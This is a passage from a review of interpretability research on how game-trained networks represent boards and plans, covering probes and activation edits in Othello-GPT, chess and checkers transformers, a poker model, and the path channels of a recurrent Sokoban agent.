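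The new labels also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the internal board and left an average of 0.02 errors.

A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white pieces would have concluded that Othello-GPT has no usable representation of the board. When researchers compare networks, a second network could likewise seem to lack a representation because they probed it for the wrong features.

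### How the network computes the board

Nanda and colleagues traced part of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares players have used, and a probe applied immediately after these heads can identify the empty squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and changing that information alters its predictions.

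Othello-GPT seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves. From about move 30, the correct set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. The internal board still matters at this stage, since editing it reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network also becomes less reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that it gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice. The total rose over the game to 7.1% at move 58.

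Researchers raised a more basic objection in 2024 after reverse-engineering Othello-GPT. They concluded that it probably computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a few squares. One rule applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and B4 and C4 are already occupied. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's, which is right if the move captured B4 and C4. But the rule sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers then have to correct the board.

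The model also computes legal moves from the board piecemeal. Any of 1,036 disc patterns can make an Othello move legal, and the project found 610 neurons that respond almost perfectly to small groups of these patterns. Other neurons mainly track the move number, which helps because corners and edges are rarely playable early. Singh and colleagues, whose work Cao and colleagues summarize, later automated the search by fitting a decision tree to every MLP neuron. They too found neurons that detect trapped lines of discs, mostly in two of the later layers.

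One reply is that a transformer could hardly work without many local rules. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay 60 moves in sequence. It has to check many lines at the same time, and even a textbook program for finding legal moves would look like many local checks if it ran in parallel. The same computation can be described as one algorithm or as hundreds of rules, as is true of breadth-first search. This is a good argument for why the rules are local, but it doesn't explain why some of them give wrong results, which an exact parallel procedure would not do.

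With so many small rules, two networks could build the same board in quite different ways.

### Smaller and larger models

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello transformers with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads. They also found the "mine" and "yours" coding. The smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and the largest 99.9%. Linear probes recovered the board state from all of the networks, and probe accuracy after the first layer was similar whether the network had one, four or eight layers.

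The networks' use of their internal boards depended on depth. Hazineh and colleagues took two possible moves from the same position and replaced the network's internal board after one move with its board after the other. If the network uses this board, its predictions should change to match. They did in the eight-layer network and in one with four layers and a single head, but not in the one-layer network. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there.

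The averages cover only 50 games, and editing a single layer can miss a second copy of the information. But a one-layer network has little room for later steps that could use the board. The board representation appears at every size tested but seems to influence the choice of move only in the deeper networks. Induction heads could also be present without being important, but they became less important in larger models.

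In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The largest have about 7 billion parameters, nearly 300 times as many as Othello-GPT. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to learn from.

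To compare the models' internal representations, Yuan and Søgaard borrowed a method for matching word meanings across languages. They fed the same partial games to two models and recorded the activations in each model's last layer. They then looked for a linear map $W$ that brings one set of activations as close as possible to the other:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the activations of the two models. The supervised version learns the map from pairs of activations that come from the same position. The unsupervised version learns it without these pairings, by making the two sets of activations hard to tell apart. The score is the cosine similarity after mapping, where 100% means that the activations point in the same direction.

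Similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%. GPT-2 and Bart, which have different architectures, scored 93% on random games in the supervised version. The abstract reports "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding", but only the models' accuracy at predicting legal moves reaches that level.

Yuan and Søgaard call this more solid evidence for an internal board than the earlier probing studies, which seems too strong. The similarity scores come from models trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games these models' top predictions were illegal 27–38% of the time. The models can't all have represented the board accurately, so their similarity must partly reflect something else, such as the move number or which squares are full. The scores also compare whole activations rather than the board specifically, and the study did not edit the activations to test what information the models use.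 The study shows convincingly that large models of different designs can learn Othello's rules from moves alone. It is weaker evidence that they share a board representation, and it doesn't show that they share a circuit.

Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row, to test longer-term planning. With the full set of random games, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. But a model can produce a legal second move by updating the board after the first, without having chosen the first move because of what follows.

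### Tests of a coherent world model

A network can predict legal moves well without tracking the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A column is a legal move until it fills up, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

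"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed two stricter tests. In the compression test, two different sequences of moves lead to the same board, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different boards, and the model should allow continuations that are legal on only one board after the sequence that leads to it, but not after the other. The paper applied both tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained. It also replaced some of the networks' moves with random legal ones to see whether the networks could still finish the game legally.

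| Measure | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Lowest nonlinear probe error | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Share of true distinctions found | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 97% | 5% |

The compression test is especially strict for the championship network. A model counts as allowing a move if it gives the move a probability above 1%, and a single disagreement in 30 sampled continuations is a failure. A network that imitates experts gives many legal moves a probability near zero, so small differences can easily push a move across the threshold. The championship network's results with randomly replaced moves are harder to dismiss, since it completed only 66% of games legally even when just 1% of moves were replaced.

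Vafa and colleagues' tests support an internal board in the random-game network and count against a reliable one in the championship network. The two networks have the same architecture and size, so training data alone can determine whether a coherent board appears. The championship games were strategic, but there were also far fewer of them, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. This matters for research on planning because only the strategic games reward it.

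In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on the board position when they learn something new. They assigned each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained an Othello model further on a small sample. If the model generalizes by position, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same one. The transformer did so about 70% of the time, no more often than a transformer with no Othello training. Four other architectures, two older recurrent networks and two versions of Mamba, also scored poorly.

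All five models tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a Mamba model to output the board itself, it often made mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They concluded that the models often recover "enough of" the board to work out what is legal. This is consistent with the editing experiments, because a network can contain an accurate board and use it to predict moves, yet rely on something else when further training changes its weights. But it does suggest that the training task shapes what recurs across architectures, and a network trained only on legality may lack board information that a planner would need.

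### Changed rules and scrambled moves

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the game but kept the architecture and size of the original Othello-GPT. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, so the middle disc of three doesn't change. In a second, players can place a disc next to any of their own, and trapped discs disappear. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square. The researchers trained networks on an equal mix of two games and fitted separate board probes for each game.

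With the changed flipping rule, the probe directions for the two games were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers. With disappearing discs, the similarity was about 0.67, but a probe from normal Othello could still edit the variant's board almost as well as the variant's own probe. With scrambled tokens, the similarity was only 0.03, but it rose to 0.98 after a rotation, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes given the same treatment. A single rotation of the network's activations, applied at almost any layer, turned correct predictions for one token scheme into correct predictions for the other.

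The high score for shuffled probes shows that alignment alone can create a lot of similarity. The right baseline depends on the number of vectors and their length, so 0.68 doesn't apply to Yuan and Søgaard's models, but their scores should still be compared with a baseline of this kind.

Using one internal board for both games creates a problem when the same moves lead to different positions under the two sets of rules. For the variant with a changed flipping rule, Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit that handles the conflict. The MLP in layer 4 marks the squares that differ between the two games, and one attention head in layer 5 passes this information to that layer's MLP. The researchers steered the circuit on sequences legal in both games and measured how the network divided its probability between moves legal only in normal Othello and moves legal only in the variant. The normal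 Othello moves received 48% without steering, 68% with steering towards normal Othello, and 1% with steering towards the variant.

The network handled the variant with disappearing discs differently. Random games under those rules almost always become illegal in normal Othello within about 12 moves, so a longer sequence that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from normal Othello. The network settled on normal Othello early, its representation of the variant's board degraded, and only steering in layers 2 and 3 could bring the variant back. How a network chooses between rules therefore depends on how often the two games overlap in training, even when the architecture and size stay the same.

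In each of these comparisons, both games share one set of weights, which favors reusing the same board format. This doesn't apply to networks trained separately, so the result doesn't show that they would arrive at the same format. Chawla and colleagues also tested only one size of network, which leaves open whether larger models would share as much.

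## Board states inside transformers trained on chess and other games

Chess is a harder test than Othello. It has twelve kinds of piece instead of two colours of disc, the pieces move, and the usual notation often leaves out where a piece came from. "Nf3" means only that a knight moves to f3, so a reader has to know where both knights stand to tell which one moved.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The input is a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the network learns to predict the next character. The networks have the same width, but one has 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. Neither received a board or any rules, yet 99.6% of the smaller network's moves and 99.8% of the larger one's were legal.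 By the tenth turn, each of 100 randomly sampled games had a move sequence that did not appear in the training data, so the networks weren't replaying memorized games.

Karvonen suspected that the Othello network trained on championship games represented the board unreliably because it had seen too few games, not because the play was strategic. Chess networks trained on about 120 times as many human games did form a usable representation of the board from strategic play. This supports Karvonen's explanation, although the game was also different.

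### Reading and editing the chessboard

Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to pick one of 13 options (empty, or one of the twelve pieces). The probes reached nearly the same accuracy in both networks:

| Measure | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy per square | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Best accuracy on an untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Layer by which the board is accurate | 6 | 12 |
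| Moves legal on the altered board, network unedited | 41.0% | 40.5% |
| Moves legal on the altered board, network edited | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| Win rate against Stockfish's weakest level | 46% | 64% |

Accuracy per square understates the difference between the boards decoded from the two networks. On a 64-square board, 99.1% accuracy means an average of 0.58 wrong squares per position, and 99.6% means 0.26. If errors were independent, the probes would get the whole board right 56% of the time in the smaller network and 77% in the larger one. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, so the true percentages may be higher.

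To test whether the networks use this information, Karvonen removed pieces from the internal board. If a network was about to move its pawn from c2 to c3, for example, he subtracted the probe's "my pawn on c2" direction from the residual stream and left the list of moves unchanged. He then sampled five new moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn. Without the edit, the network usually moves the missing piece, so only about 41% of its moves are legal on that board. With the edit, more than 90% were. The edits also blurred the positions of other pieces, and some of the remaining failures came from using the same edit strength for every position. When Karvonen searched for a suitable strength for each move, he could make about 98% of the edits work.

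Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the experiment on their own 12-layer network of roughly 85 million parameters. They trained it on a different notation, which gives each move's starting and ending squares. In one example, White opens with a pawn to e4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5. The network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing Black's pawn. They then edited the network's internal board so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, which leaves the e4 pawn with no legal move. After the edit, the network gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn.

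Across nearly 500,000 edits that deleted a piece, the network gave an average of 88.8% of its probability to moves legal on the altered board, compared with 41% without an edit. Edits using random vectors of the same length left its most probable move unchanged 98.75% of the time. These figures are very close to Karvonen's, despite differences in notation, size and training data.

The result depended on the tool used to make the edits. Davis and colleagues also built edits from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a few active features from a large set. Those edits achieved only about 41%, hardly better than no edit.

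### A dispute over whether the networks use the board

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks with almost the same design as Davis and colleagues' (12 layers, 86 million parameters), varying the games and the training objective. They reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that in most of the networks the board that a probe reads has no causal role in the choice of move.

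The first evidence came from an adversary that plays White and always makes the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. But the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against one trained on 10 million random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 39% of games from familiar openings, but in 86% when each side had first made 30 random moves.

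A second adversary tried to confuse the probe instead, and it was often weaker than an opponent that moved at random. When it did provoke an illegal move, the probe's board usually showed that the move was illegal, so the correct board was present in the activations even though the network broke the rules. This was true of at least 80% of such moves in the ordinary next-token networks trained on the largest datasets.

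Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which change to the last layer's activations would most improve the next-token prediction, and which would most improve the probe's prediction of the board. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every network, so they concluded that the two tasks rely on separate parts of the representation.

This last argument is limited because it covers only the last layer, by which point the network may have finished using the board. In Karvonen's 8-layer network, single-layer edits succeeded 85.5% of the time in the middle of the network but only 42.5% at the end, and board edits in the last layers of Othello networks failed. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit the middle layers, so their result doesn't contradict the successful edits. The illegal moves are stronger evidence. They suggest that the board influences the choice of move without fully controlling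 it, especially in unfamiliar positions.

Successful edits can also mislead. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examined a chess transformer with 270 million parameters for absolute pins, in which a piece cannot move because it would expose its own king. A linear probe found the pins, and changing activations along the probe's direction altered the network's evaluation of the position. But control experiments, including one with a placebo direction for a broader concept, weakened the case that the pin itself was responsible for the change. A placebo direction is a stricter control than a random vector, which may miss everything the network uses. Board edits still pass a fairly demanding test, since the new moves have to fit a specific altered position.

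### An estimate of the players' skill

A network can predict human moves better if it takes the players' strength into account, a factor absent from random legal games. Karvonen trained probes to distinguish players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from players above 2050. Accuracy was 88.6% in the smaller network and 90.5% in the larger, compared with about 70% in untrained networks. These probes were most accurate in the final layer, while probes for the board state peaked in an earlier layer.

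To change the network's estimate of player skill, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the resulting vector to the network. In games from the normal starting position, this raised the larger network's win rate against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector lowered the win rate to 11.9%.

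The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves. The larger network's win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, and the smaller one's from 15.7% to 31.3%. Random moves resemble very weak play, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skilled. Karvonen argues that the network predicts weak moves to match, and that the vector restores some of its ability. If so, a network trained by imitation may be able to find better moves than it normally plays, which makes it harder to judge planning from its play.

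### What changes with size

Karvonen's 16-layer network represented the board more accurately than the 8-layer network, but no earlier. The 8-layer network had an accurate board by layer 6 and the 16-layer network by layer 12, three-quarters of the way through in both cases. If a network had to finish computing the board before planning ahead, the 16-layer network would have four layers left for planning, compared with two in the 8-layer network. It would have ten if it also finished the board by layer 6. The limit may be looser in practice, since parts of the board could be ready sooner.

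In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) compared networks of four depths, all with the same width and training settings, trained on 22,607 human games of checkers. They used linear probes to classify each of the 32 playable squares as "mine", "yours" or empty.

| Layers | Parameters | Best probe accuracy | Untrained network | Generated games with only legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 million | 72.6% | 76.1% | 0% |
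| 2 | 6.3 million | 79.2% | 76.4% | 93% |
| 4 | 12.6 million | 80.0% | 76.1% | 100% |
| 8 | 25 million | 86.6% | 75.7% | 100% |

Deeper networks represented the board more accurately, but still far less accurately than in chess, perhaps because there were so few games. At any given layer, deeper and shallower networks were about equally accurate (78% to 80% at layer 2 in all three networks that have one), so the gain came from the additional layers. In chess, the deeper network spread the same work over more layers, so the results for the two games differ on how depth affects the computation.

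The checkers results also show that probe accuracy can be a poor guide to legal play. The 2-layer network produced mostly legal games even though its probe barely beat the untrained baseline. An 8-layer network trained on 16 million random games produced very few legal moves, although its probe accuracy reached 87.2%. Joshi and colleagues used only probes and made no edits, so they did not show that any of these networks uses its board.

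It is less clear whether the representation changes form as networks grow. Karvonen labelled pieces "mine" and "yours", as in Othello, but trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves. On White's moves, "mine" always means white, so his probes would work equally well with "white" and "black" labels. Davis and colleagues used "white" and "black" labels throughout, and linear probes still read the board reliably, although those labels had failed with linear probes in Othello. This might be because chess pieces never change colour, whereas Othello discs flip constantly. But neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues compared probe directions across networks of different sizes, so the format could vary even where the accuracy doesn't. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm by which one chess transformer computes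 its board. Applying the same analysis to networks of several sizes would show whether the algorithm recurs too.

None of these studies varied the number of parameters alone. Karvonen and Joshi et al. both changed the number of layers, so depth and parameter count rose together, and no study compared networks of different widths at the same depth. They also reported only one network at each depth for a given set of games, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

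In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) tested more sizes, from 3 to 43 million parameters, but increased width and depth together. They trained their networks to output the exact position after every move, so the results show how well a network can learn to track the board, not whether it would learn to from predicting moves alone. They compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, which update a stored state after each move. The recurrent networks did much better at the two smallest sizes. At the largest size, all four designs gave the exact position at least 99.95% of the time in human games. In random games of the same length, accuracy ranged from 96.6% to 99.0%. One recurrent design scored 98.7% on those games but only 61.2% on random games at their original, longer lengths. Even larger networks with near-perfect accuracy on human games can therefore fail on unfamiliar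 ones.

### Card games and general language models

In poker, part of the state is hidden. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-2-style transformer on more than two million simulated hands of Texas hold'em. Nonlinear probes identified the type of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 98% of the time, and linear probes did so about 80% of the time. A nonlinear probe also estimated the player's chance of winning without access to the opponents' cards. Its estimates correlated with the simulated values at 0.59, so they accounted for only about a third of the variation.

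Both kinds of information were clearest in the early layers, whereas the chess model used most of its layers to compute the board. The hand-type result is less convincing as a result, because early activations still contain the visible cards, and a nonlinear probe could compute a pair from them. The study used only probes, so it does not show whether the network uses either kind of information.

Research on Go and Connect Four often can't show whether a model reconstructs the board from earlier moves, because the player receives it directly. AlphaZero, which learned both chess and Go, had the board and rules built in. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), language models played four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board, but each prompt included the current position, so the models didn't need to work it out.

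General language models are far larger than any of these specialised networks, but most evidence about how they track the board comes from their outputs. In an early example of this approach, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used prompts to test small transformers trained on chess. If the notation gives the starting square first, a researcher can supply that square and see where the network would move the piece. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach with general models. It asked them for the position after a list of moves, then compared the legal moves available from their answer with those available from the true position. The models had trouble keeping the position coherent over long games.

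*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained language models on chess by reinforcement learning and compared prompts that gave the current board with prompts that gave only the moves. It concluded that the models lacked substantial chess knowledge, though newer models may do considerably better. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that openings, annotated games and discussions of chess are abundant in training text, so good play may come from familiarity. A model that reasons in writing can also track the pieces in its text. Output tests like these therefore don't show whether a model's activations represent the board or whether its moves depend on that representation.

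### Tracking the board without planning

A network with a perfect internal board could still choose its moves with heuristics, such as recapturing whenever the opponent takes a piece, or castling as soon as the squares between king and rook are empty. A network that uses such rules would also pass the editing tests. If a researcher deletes the pawn on c2 from the internal board, a rule that would have moved that pawn no longer applies and another rule supplies a legal move, just as a network that searches would find a different line.

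Karvonen suggests that his networks compute the board state and a range of possible moves, and that the skill estimate then affects which move they select in the final layers. This process would not require comparing where the moves lead. The 16-layer network won considerably more games than the 8-layer one, although both represented the board accurately, so it probably had a better way of choosing moves. Either better learned patterns or look-ahead could explain the difference.

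To tell these apart, researchers need to find a representation of a future move and change it without changing the current board. They can do this in a network such as Leela Chess Zero, which receives the position as input and so never has to track the board.

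## How a recurrent network plans in Sokoban

Agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban also receive the current position at every move, so researchers need to search their activations only for future moves. The best understood of these agents is DRC(3,3), a recurrent network with about 1.29 million parameters. Researchers have traced much of its planning to individual weights, which they have not done for any of the board-game transformers.

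### The game and the network

A Sokoban player walks around a grid of walls and floor, pushing boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. A box can also block the way to another box. Because such mistakes are permanent, a player who always makes the most obvious push will fail many levels.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) family of agents. The Sokoban levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid, with walls around the edge. The "unfiltered" levels come directly from a level generator, while the medium and hard sets contain only levels that earlier trained agents had failed to solve.

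The agents learned by model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries moves, receives rewards, and adjusts its weights to make rewarded moves more likely. No agent was given the rules or a program to simulate the results of its moves. In a later replication, the agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

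The network's activations keep the shape of the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers in the surrounding 3×3 block, using a small table of weights called a kernel, which is the same for every square. One run through the three layers is a tick, and the network performs three ticks per move:

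$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)$$

Here $f$ is one tick, $x_t$ is the encoded picture of the board, and $s_{t-1}$ contains the activations left over from the previous move. The network can therefore continue an unfinished computation from one move to the next. After the third tick, an MLP converts the last layer's activations into probabilities for moving up, down, left and right.

### More time, more levels solved

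Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. A large single-pass network solved 96%, and an agent with a built-in mechanism for simulating the future solved 84%.

To test the effect of extra computing time, researchers held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the agent gained no new information, but the network kept running. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

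Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, replicated the agent and found a similar gain. Six thinking steps raised its solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. On the medium levels, the agent solved 6.9% that it had failed without the extra time, but failed 2.2% that it had solved. In the newly solved levels, the agent without thinking time had placed its first box about four steps too early. In one of them, it pushed a box in a way that cut off another box from its target. With thinking time, it placed the boxes in an order that left room for both.

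The agent also gains computing time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles start within the first five steps, and giving the agent six thinking steps eliminates about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. This is good evidence that most of the circles give the agent time to compute, although it has no explicit "wait" action.

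None of this proves that the network represents future moves, because extra time could help any recurrent computation that needs several rounds to settle, including one that improves a heuristic score for the next move.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan inside a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them.

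They began with probes that predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe chooses between the four directions and "never". The simplest probes used only the 32 activations at the square itself, so they had just 160 weights, yet they did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares helped very little, which suggests that the network stores information about what will happen at each square in the activations at that square. The 2024 study's probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

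Bush and colleagues then drew the predictions as arrows on the board and followed them over time. The arrows usually formed connected routes that grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several routes developing at once. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor by the shortest route, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box and target. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor.

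They chose these examples from handmade levels, so they also averaged over 1,000 episodes. They held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and compared the decoded plan at each tick with what the agent later did. The match improved as the ticks passed. So the plan was still developing while the board stayed the same, as expected if extra time helps by improving the plan.

To test whether the agent acts on the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in others it had to push a box to a target. The unedited agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route, and added a direction vector that pointed the agent or box onto the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They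 tested 200 levels of each kind, which they made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

| Layer edited | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For agent routes, the success rates of random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some random vectors must have worked quite often. The probe vectors were much more consistent. The edits specified only the start of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. But closing one of two routes in a simple level leaves few alternatives, so these success rates probably overstate how easily researchers can rewrite a plan in general.

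The 2024 study tested harder levels and found that edits gave weaker control over the agent. Editing the planned box direction changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. For edits to the agent's own planned direction, the corresponding figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go and work out the agent's steps from that.

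### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's channels and weights directly rather than relying only on probes. They found that many of the 96 channels contain a readable plan. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box down from there. They call 59 of the channels path channels, of which 20 represent box movements, 10 represent agent movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight represent the next move, eight mainly mark targets and other objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

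Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps about 10 to 50 ahead. This lets the network plan two pushes from the same square. If one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downward, a long-term channel stores the downward push until the first box has gone, and then a short-term channel stores it.

The network starts its routes from the picture of the board. The first two layers, which encode this picture, have no nonlinearity, so researchers can multiply their weights with those of the next layer to get a single 9×9 kernel that shows directly how the colours on the board affect a path channel. These kernels mark a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading towards each target.

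Other kernels then extend the marks. Along one row, the process in a "box right" channel looks roughly like this:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x) = r(x) + a\,r(x-1) + b\,r(x+1)$$

The value $r(x)$ is high if the plan includes pushing a box right from square $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. The term with $a$ extends the route forward. A box pushed right from square 3 lands on square 4, where the agent can push it right again. The term with $b$ extends the route backward. A box has to reach square 5 before it can leave, and a push right from square 4 would move it there.

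Suppose a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 8. The plan needs a right push from each of squares 1 to 7, and it starts with marks on 1 and 7. After one round, the marks cover 1, 2, 6 and 7. After two, only square 4 is unmarked, and the third round completes the route. Working forward from the box alone would take six rounds.

Separate turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "box down" to "box right". Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so routes tend to continue straight until something blocks them. Together, the kernels contain part of a transition model, a representation of how each move changes the board. The network learned this without being trained to predict the next position.

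Walls and targets stop a route by adding negative values to the path channels. The extension kernels can also spread these negative values back along a route, erasing it from the blocked end. In a 20×20 test level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It continued straight because the weights for continuing straight are larger, turned at a wall, and ran into another wall. A negative value at that second wall then spread back and weakened the route as far as the junction. The other branch grew stronger and eventually connected to the box.

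To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values near the wall positive. The network then kept the blocked route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term channels. They attribute the difference to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as choosing between competing directions.

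That choice is a winner-takes-all process. At each square, every short-term direction channel strengthens itself and weakens the others, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. Long-term channels don't take part, so later pushes can stay in the plan without interfering with the next push.

Once the network has a route for a box, the agent-movement channels copy it with a shift, because the agent must stand behind a box to push it. To push a box down, for instance, the agent must stand on the square above it. Other kernels extend the agent's path to that square. A final group of channels picks out the next step and spreads it across the grid, where the MLP reads it.

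### Two equal routes, tick by tick

In one test level, the target is below and to the right of the box. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are the same length.

1. By the second tick before the agent's first move, the encoder has marked parts of both routes. The "down" and "right" channels have similar values at the box's square.
2. Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels extend both routes from the box and from the target. The turn kernels add the corners, and negative values keep the routes from running past the target or into obstacles.
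3. By the third tick before the second move, the winner-takes-all process has settled the choice at the box's square. "Down" wins because its channels strengthen themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do.
4. The extension kernels continue to stabilize the winning route until the second tick before the third move.

A small calculation with invented weights shows how the tie breaks. Let $D$ and $R$ be the values for "down" and "right" at the box's square, both starting at 0.5:

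$$D_{\text{new}} = 1.6D - 0.5R, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = 1.5R - 0.5D$$

After one round, $D$ is 0.55 and $R$ is still 0.50. After three rounds, $D$ is 0.77 and $R$ is 0.40, and after five, $R$ is negative. The real network also squashes the values to keep them bounded, but $D$ pulls ahead of $R$ in the same way.

When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The network therefore represents both routes for a time, until these connections remove one.

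### How much this explains

To measure how much the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information these channels had stored from earlier computation and recalculated their values from the current board. The channels could still respond to what was visible but could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. For a fairer comparison between groups of equal size, they also erased a random set of 37 path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

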